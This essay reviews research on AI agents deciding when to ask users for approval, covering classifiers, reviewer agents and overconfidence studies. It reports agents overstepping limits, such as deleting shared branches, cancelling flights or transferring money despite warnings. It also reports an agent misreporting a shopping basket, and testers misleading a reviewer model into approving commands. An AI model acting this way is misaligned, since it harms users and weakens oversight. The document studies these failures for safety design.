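Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

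The second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of them, and the full process missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the model and its rules.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates the classifier stops about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions, so roughly five out of six blocks are unnecessary. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But if users who review the blocked actions see mostly false alarms, they may start to approve blocked actions by reflex too.

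The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the reviewing model typically does see the agent's updates and the results of its actions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives the reviewing model more information to judge by but also exposes it to more text that might mislead it.

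Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval only to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second Codex agent can now give that approval instead of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

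Manual approval would have interrupted that user 720 times. But someone who gets three questions in 10,000 actions will probably have to work out what the agent has been doing before answering any of them. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

### Old branches and somebody else's job

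The request to clean up old branches is based on a real type of failure. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In one, an agent given this instruction listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete them.

The agent knew the branches' names but not whether the user meant to include the shared ones. She had authority over her own branches but perhaps not over other people's. Her account evidently gave the agent access to the server, and the agent treated her vague request as permission to use it. It could have asked her first but didn't. Friday had similarly read too much into a few examples when it volunteered Tambe for a presentation, but it had asked him before doing so.

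In another case, a user of a shared computing cluster told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to somebody else. Only the user knew which job she meant. Unlike the Friday users who were away from their desks, she had just typed the request and could probably have answered a question within seconds.

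Auto mode should block both commands because neither user named the target. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's search, so it can't distinguish a job that the agent identified correctly from one that it made up. As a result, it may block a deletion that the user wanted.

In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might wrongly accept a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The current documentation is stricter. For a destructive action, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite, and her approval normally covers that action only once.

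A user's prohibition can also be lost in a long conversation. If she writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its changes to the server, the classifier blocks such commands until she lifts the ban. But Anthropic warns that the software doesn't store the ban as a rule, and the classifier instead rereads the conversation at every check. When the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it and may drop the message, which would end the ban. A written deny rule avoids this because, like a KAoS prohibition, it exists outside the conversation.

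### Handing over the browser

A coding agent's mistakes are easier to catch because developers can test code before they use it, whereas a wrong booking on a website may go unnoticed until the day of the trip. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works in a browser the user can take over. In the paper's example, an employee wants a shuttle to work the next day. She corrects the agent's plan to use the right booking page and specifies her pickup location. While the agent is working, she interrupts it and chooses a different seat by clicking on the page herself.

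When a user takes over from the agent in Magentic-UI, the interface shows that she is in control and prompts her to tell the agent about any changes, so the system relies on her to report what she did. The Trestle robots had a similar problem with operators who did more than the expected task.

The agent then has her enter her payment details and approve the booking. Its browser is separate from hers and doesn't share her saved logins. Of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI, some wanted the convenience of an agent that knew their passwords, while others wanted to keep full control of them.

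Magentic-UI sorts actions into three groups to decide when to ask for the user's approval. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead without it, while always irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, require it. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so a language model decides in each case whether to ask. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the second model replaces the user's approval.

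A few sentences of plain English allow the agent to ask for help if the task is unclear or it is stuck, but only after it has done its best without the user. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by trying out the system informally. They couldn't optimise the wording because they had no data on when an interruption would have been right.

### Occasional help from simulated users

To measure how much help from users affects performance, researchers ran Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. Language models played the part of the users.

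| Setting | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues present this as evidence that light human feedback can greatly improve an agent's results. But the user with extra information had a human-written plan for solving each question, often with the answer in it. The researchers told this user not to reveal answers, but it did so in up to 6 percent of cases. It also commented on the agent's plan beforehand. In 18 percent of cases, the agent produced no final answer and the user supplied one.

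That 18 percent is about 29 questions, and the improvement over the agent alone is about 35. If most of the supplied answers were correct, they account for much of the gain, and the agent's requests for help account for less of it than it appears from the table. A simulated user is also always available to reply, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that a real user could step in without being asked, which the simulated ones could not.

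### What real users missed

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve real users, all employees of a large technology company, each run three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that hit technical faults or ran out of time, the person and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

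In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items and the user believed it, but the basket contained only two. Another user noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. The agent also made assumptions without asking. In one session it assumed the user did not live in Washington State, although residency could affect the price.

Participants found the agent's record of its work long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays with another twelve people. Participants discovered the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, because they tended to accept the result when the process looked reasonable. They discovered the most errors with a list of the task's requirements checked against the answer.

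They then built a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original display that the agent was right.

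## Does the classical model fit language-model agents?

Magentic-UI's developers wrote a few sentences of English telling their agent when to ask for help. Friday, the Electric Elves assistant, calculated when to ask. The calculation required the quality of Friday's decision and of the user's, how soon the user would answer, the harm from waiting, and a way to gain more time. To plan several steps ahead, Friday also needed a list of the possible actions and states. Scerri and colleagues assumed that once Friday had a strategy, it would carry out the steps in order.

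Friday's designers could supply most of these numbers by hand because Friday made only four kinds of decision. A language-model agent may receive a request nobody foresaw, so the numbers have to come from the model itself or from another program.

### Rating its own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 software repairs each. After each repair, a second agent running on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

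| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, and scaling them down wouldn't be enough because they also barely separated good repairs from bad ones. Given one successful and one failed repair, the GPT reviewer rated the successful one higher only about 58 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Asking for estimates during the work didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell as the work went on in 97 percent of tasks, and it fell slightly more in the tasks that succeeded, so an agent that called for help whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt people for little reason.

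Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line addition an 85 percent chance of being correct, though the repair had failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the repair 25 percent. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so it didn't make the reviewer better at telling them apart.

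Later work found a smaller error in a stronger open model. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, while two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

A model may handle risk badly because its reasoning is poor or because its estimate of success is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs, of which each model could do about half. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. All the models were overconfident, but their choices roughly maximised expected utility given their own estimates. The classical calculation would therefore not have helped them, because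 it would have used the same overconfident estimates.

After failing at some jobs, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 began to turn down more of them and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Newer Claude models were also less overconfident than older ones, though Barkan and colleagues found no such trend in the GPT or Llama families. All these models are now old, and the newest ones may well be better.

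### An error that hides itself

How much harm does overconfidence do? Take the user at her desk again, whose decisions have a quality of 10 and who takes five minutes on average to reply. The assistant is right 80 percent of the time, which gives it a true quality of 4. Suppose it works out its time limit correctly but from an inflated view of its own accuracy. All the figures are illustrative:

| Accuracy the assistant assumes | Quality it gives itself | When it takes the decision back | True average value |
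|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 4 | After 24.8 minutes | 9.04 |
| 93% | 7.9 | After 14.4 minutes | 8.90 |
| 95% | 8.5 | After 11.0 minutes | 8.67 |
| 96.7% | 9 | After 6.9 minutes | 8.00 |
| 98.3% | 9.5 | It never asks | 4.00 |

An assistant that overrates itself by 13 or 15 percentage points, as GLM-5.2 did, loses the team less than half a point. At a self-rating of 9, the loss is just over a point. At 9.5, the assistant expects so little from the user that it doesn't consider even the first minute of waiting worthwhile, and the team gets 4 points instead of a possible 9.04. The coding agents overrated themselves by 34 to 55 percentage points. Percentages from software repairs don't transfer directly to meetings, but an error of that size would put an assistant well above the self-rating at which it stops asking.

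The error in the last row is also the hardest to correct. When the assistant rates itself correctly, the user answers before the time limit in 143 cases out of 144. The assistant can compare each answer with what it would have done, and the two will differ about one time in five. An assistant that rates itself 9 still gets an answer in three cases out of four, but one that rates itself 9.5 gets none, so it loses the evidence that its rating is wrong. Underconfidence is easier to correct because an assistant that rates itself too low keeps asking and keeps finding that it was right.

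In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models learned the result of every job they took. A calendar assistant may not learn that it wrongly cancelled a meeting. Its user may complain, or she may never discover that the assistant cancelled it.

One remedy is for the assistant to ask occasionally even when it calculates that it should not. The assistant that rates itself 9.5 calculates that a question with the 24.8-minute limit loses about 0.4 points, so asking in one case out of twenty would seem to lose 0.02 points per decision. After twenty such questions, the user would have corrected it about four times, whereas its self-rating implies less than one correction. This works only if the user pays attention to the questions and someone or something then revises the rating.

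### The user and the clock

Recent theory often leaves out the user's delay. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule by which an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

If making a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. The rule treats the person's choice as the right answer and doesn't depend on when she gives it. That makes it a single choice between asking and acting, like LookOut's, with no plan for what to do if she doesn't answer.

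An agent could estimate a user's response rate from the timestamps of her past replies. Her decision quality is harder to estimate, and it may depend on how often the agent asks. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused fewer of them as a session went on. Scerri and colleagues treated the user's decision quality as constant in most of their calculations. An agent that did the same would overestimate the value of asking another question after it had already asked many.

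The wait cost depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose an assistant is moving a meeting with ten guests and stops to ask the user a question after notifying three of them. Until the user replies, three guests have the new time and seven have the old one, which is worse than if the assistant had asked before notifying anyone. A wait cost that grows only with time, as in Friday's model, would not capture this difference. Mirsky and colleagues write that models for modern agents must account for uncertain tool outcomes, permissions and whether people are available, as well as delay.

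### Buying time by undoing

Friday gained time by postponing the meeting. A software agent can often act now instead and reverse the action if the user objects. Scerri and colleagues left this option out of their model. For such reversals, *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which it treats as data that a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which may be partly or wholly permanent.

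So the agent has to know which of its actions it can't take back, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask about the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs.

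The models held back correctly in 58.5 percent of cases when the task was to change something and in 61.8 percent when it was only to produce a report. They were no more careful when making changes, though a sensible person would be. When told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was missing and then transferred $500 anyway. In cases where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool's output had already shown it to the agent.

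These models all came out before September 2026, so the scores may understate what agents can do now. But getting better at tasks won't necessarily fix the problem. Liu and colleagues found that newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly at holding back.

In the *AURA-Eval* (2026) scenarios that offered no safe way to do the task, about 20 percent of the outputs from frontier models showed no awareness of risk. Unsafe actions fell most sharply when a model explicitly assessed a danger rather than just noticing it, although some models assessed the danger and still went ahead.

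Even an action with an undo button may be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several recovery methods and found that restoring an old copy of a file could erase a paragraph that someone else had added in the meantime. Merging the versions undid the agent's edit and kept the other person's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they overlapped, the merging procedure postponed the recovery, leaving the conflict unresolved. The time an undo option provides therefore shrinks as more people share the file, and it depends on whether a colleague happens to open it.

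### Actions, states and forecasts

Friday's delay MDP needed 2,800 states for one meeting. Two meetings whose delays affected each other could need up to 2,800 × 2,800, or 7.84 million states. This is an illustrative upper limit that good engineering would reduce, but nobody could write such a model for every task a person might type into an agent.

Listing only the actions is more practical. Waghmare and Sufi classify 536 tools from 20 providers into five classes, from calls that change nothing to calls that nobody can undo. The details of a call can change its class, and unlisted tools go into the most cautious one. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list, and most of the others were higher. Part of the gap came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could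 reverse it, so an agent can't treat reversibility as a fixed property to look up for each tool.

The model also has to look ahead, which the first version of Friday did not do. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) covers programs that forecast what an agent will do next and whether it will be dangerous. Several missed many more of the dangerous cases once they had to forecast beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but that can be misleading. If 95 of 100 actions are harmless, a program that labels every action harmless is 95 percent accurate but misses all five dangerous ones.

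In the classical model, the value of looking for evidence before acting depends on how likely a problem is and how bad it would be. According to *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), the severity of a problem and the effort of checking influenced four frontier models much more than the problem's probability did. The models that checked most often were not always the ones that stopped most often when they found something.

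### A learned tendency to ask

Even if an agent had all these inputs and they were accurate, the classical model would fit only if the agent followed the result. Friday reliably did so because its rule was explicit code. When the MDP policy selected "ask", the next instruction sent a message. A language model's tendency to ask comes from training, and nobody can determine it by reading the program.

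DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured that tendency in eight models. Each model predicted something, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose between acting on the prediction and handing the decision to a person. The researchers told the model how accurate such predictions were. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91 percent. If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, both models choose wrongly at some accuracy levels. At 65 percent accuracy, the expected harm of acting is 0.35 × 4, or 1.4 times that of handing over, yet GPT-5-mini would usually act. At 85 percent, it is only 0.6 times, yet GPT-5-nano would usually hand over.

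Adding the penalty for a mistake to the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent, or to 79 percent when the model also reasoned at length first. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65 to 76 percent with this change alone, and to 87 percent when the model also reasoned more.

Wording can also change what an agent does when it stops. In the experiments in *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents faced impossible tasks and could choose from the same seven actions under two prompts. One prompt told them to stop if the tests were logically flawed. Under that prompt, the model Fable, which otherwise tended to alert a person and then stop, shifted towards stopping without alerting anyone. It was following its instructions, but a designer who wrote that line to prevent cheating might not have realised that it would also lead to fewer reports.

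Less relevant wording can also affect whether an assistant asks a clarifying question. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measured how often assistants do so. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 percent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. The other models didn't show this sensitivity, so it may be specific to that model.

Training can make a model apply the rule much more dependably. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the stated accuracy, computed the expected cost of a mistake and compared it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of decision it had never seen. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, which they had not taught the model to find for itself, it made one up, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent.

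### Reinventing the wheel?

In 2026, developers reported that agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Mirsky and colleagues attribute the year's security incidents partly to language-model researchers' failure to draw on earlier work on agents. They write on behalf of the research community around the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS), where much of that work appeared. They count Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic: Are We Reinventing the Wheel?* (2025) and Dignum and Dignum's *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) among recent calls to reconnect the two fields.

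They propose that existing transfer-of-control methods, which weigh decision quality, delay and coordination, could govern how an agent moves between acting, seeking authorisation and returning control. The rule by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju partly supports the complaint, because it omits delay, which Scerri and colleagues had included in 2002.

The security incidents are weaker support, because an agent that disregards the limits of its task may also disregard a rule about when to ask. An enforced prohibition of the kind KAoS used would address this problem more directly than a better estimate of the user's response time.

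The argument against the classical models is that people had to build them by hand, for one narrow setting at a time. *POLAR* (2026), a modern example of this difficulty, describes a program that checks an agent's calls against a hand-written description of how each tool's effects can be reversed. People can inspect the description, but each new set of tools needs a new one, and careful writing doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Most requests to an assistant are also vague and informally stated, and Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* that traditional solvers are fragile when a problem is either.

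Mirsky and colleagues concede much of this. They call acquiring knowledge a well-recognised bottleneck of the older systems, and suggest that language models could propose the knowledge for people or programs to validate. That would make the knowledge faster to write, but the review of Waghmare and Sufi's list suggests that validating it may be the slow part.

Rachmut and colleagues tested a compromise based on adjustable autonomy. Their agents exchanged messages to work on shared puzzles, such as choosing colours so that no two neighbours matched, which is equivalent to scheduling meetings so that nobody has two at once. Some agents got only a description of the problem, some got part of a known algorithm as an outline, and some got all of it. Partial outlines consistently gave better results than no guidance. Outlines of simple local methods helped more reliably than outlines of elaborate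 searches, though one family of models, Qwen, followed neither kind closely. The results support giving agents some classical structure, but the puzzles involved no people, so the study didn't test how well such agents hand decisions to a user.

The argument about scale is also weaker for transfer of control than for planning in general. An agent needs to know a great deal about archives to reorganise one, but it needs only a few numbers about itself, the user and the delay to decide whether to ask first. A designer can therefore leave the task to the language model and write an explicit program only for the decision to hand over control.

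### A separate program that decides when to ask

Waghmare and Sufi's program looks up the reversibility class of each call before the agent makes it, and in its usual setting it requires approval for the three least reversible classes. It doesn't use the agent's confidence, so an overconfident agent still needs approval. The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, some of which contained hidden hostile instructions. In 29 runs they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, and the program would have stopped all 29 for approval. A simpler rule that required approval for every call that changes something would have caught 18. The program caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

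In the 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about once in every five calls. A person who gets that many questions may soon approve them by reflex. A rule based only on reversibility can't reduce the number much, because it would ask about an irreversible action even when the agent is almost certain to get it right.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, combine reversibility with the chance of a mistake. For each call, their program multiplies the chance that it is wrong by the harm it would do, and then by the share of mistakes that would survive a given safeguard. It adds a charge for the safeguard and picks the option with the lowest total. In the following example, each call has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The surviving shares are the ones Zhang and colleagues assumed (42 percent after an automatic check, 15 percent after a trial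 run and 4 percent after a person's approval), while the harms and charges are illustrative:

| Call | Harm if wrong | Act at once | Check automatically | Try it in a sandbox | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a draft agenda | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.042 | – |
| Tell a client the meeting is off | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | 0.057 |

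The program would run the search, try out the edit and ask about the cancellation. In a simulation that held computing use equal, the share of tasks with a serious harmful mistake was 7.0 percent with this method and 14.8 percent with one that used uncertainty alone. A simple ranking by chance times harm did slightly better, at 5.8 percent, but sent 45 percent more actions to a person. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that depended on reversibility, the share rose to 15.5 percent.

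These results depend heavily on the assumption that a person catches 96 percent of mistakes, but Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. If a person did no better with the cancelled meeting, the total for asking would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.864 + 0.05, or about 0.206, which is worse than acting at once. The program should then use the automatic check. A designer who copies the calculation without measuring how often people catch mistakes could end up with an agent that asks people about the actions they're too tired to judge.

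Neither program accounts for a person who doesn't reply. Waghmare and Sufi's replay counts the requests without modelling the replies, and the simulation applies a fixed penalty for asking, however long the person takes to answer.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) avoids that problem by having a weaker model hand over to a stronger one, which always answers. As the weaker model writes, a separate calculation updates the chance that its answer will be correct. At the last step, the weaker model should hand over if this chance is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's accuracy, *γ* is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. With illustrative values of 90 percent, 1 and 20, the threshold is 85 percent. Before the last step, the method also evaluates whether more text would make the estimate clearer, much as Friday evaluated whether to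 wait another minute.

Shaikh proves that errors in the estimated chance limit how well the method can do, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. In a test with two small coding models, handing over midway gave better results than deciding whether to hand over after the answer was complete, at equal cost. But the test used one fixed threshold, so it didn't cover the part of the method that looks ahead.

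Shaikh's method bases its estimate on records of earlier answers, so the model never has to rate itself. Trestle's software had similarly predicted success from each party's past attempts at a task. Kaddour and colleagues' results indicate that such records help only partly. After they adjusted GPT's estimates to fit its actual results, the average error almost disappeared, but the estimates were no better at telling good repairs from bad ones.

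Correcting the average would raise the true value for the assistant at the desk from 4.00 to 9.04, because the assistant would start asking. If it also knew exactly which of its decisions were wrong, it could make the other 80 percent immediately and ask only about the wrong ones, for an average value of about 9.80. The second improvement adds far fewer points, but it would spare the user four out of five questions.

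A program needs records of repeated tasks to estimate how often an assistant is right and how quickly its user replies. A user who has had 250 meetings in seven months provides plenty of them. An agent that reorganises a company's archive does so only once, so the separate program would have to use figures from tasks that merely look similar, or follow a fixed rule such as requiring the agent to ask before doing anything it can't undo.
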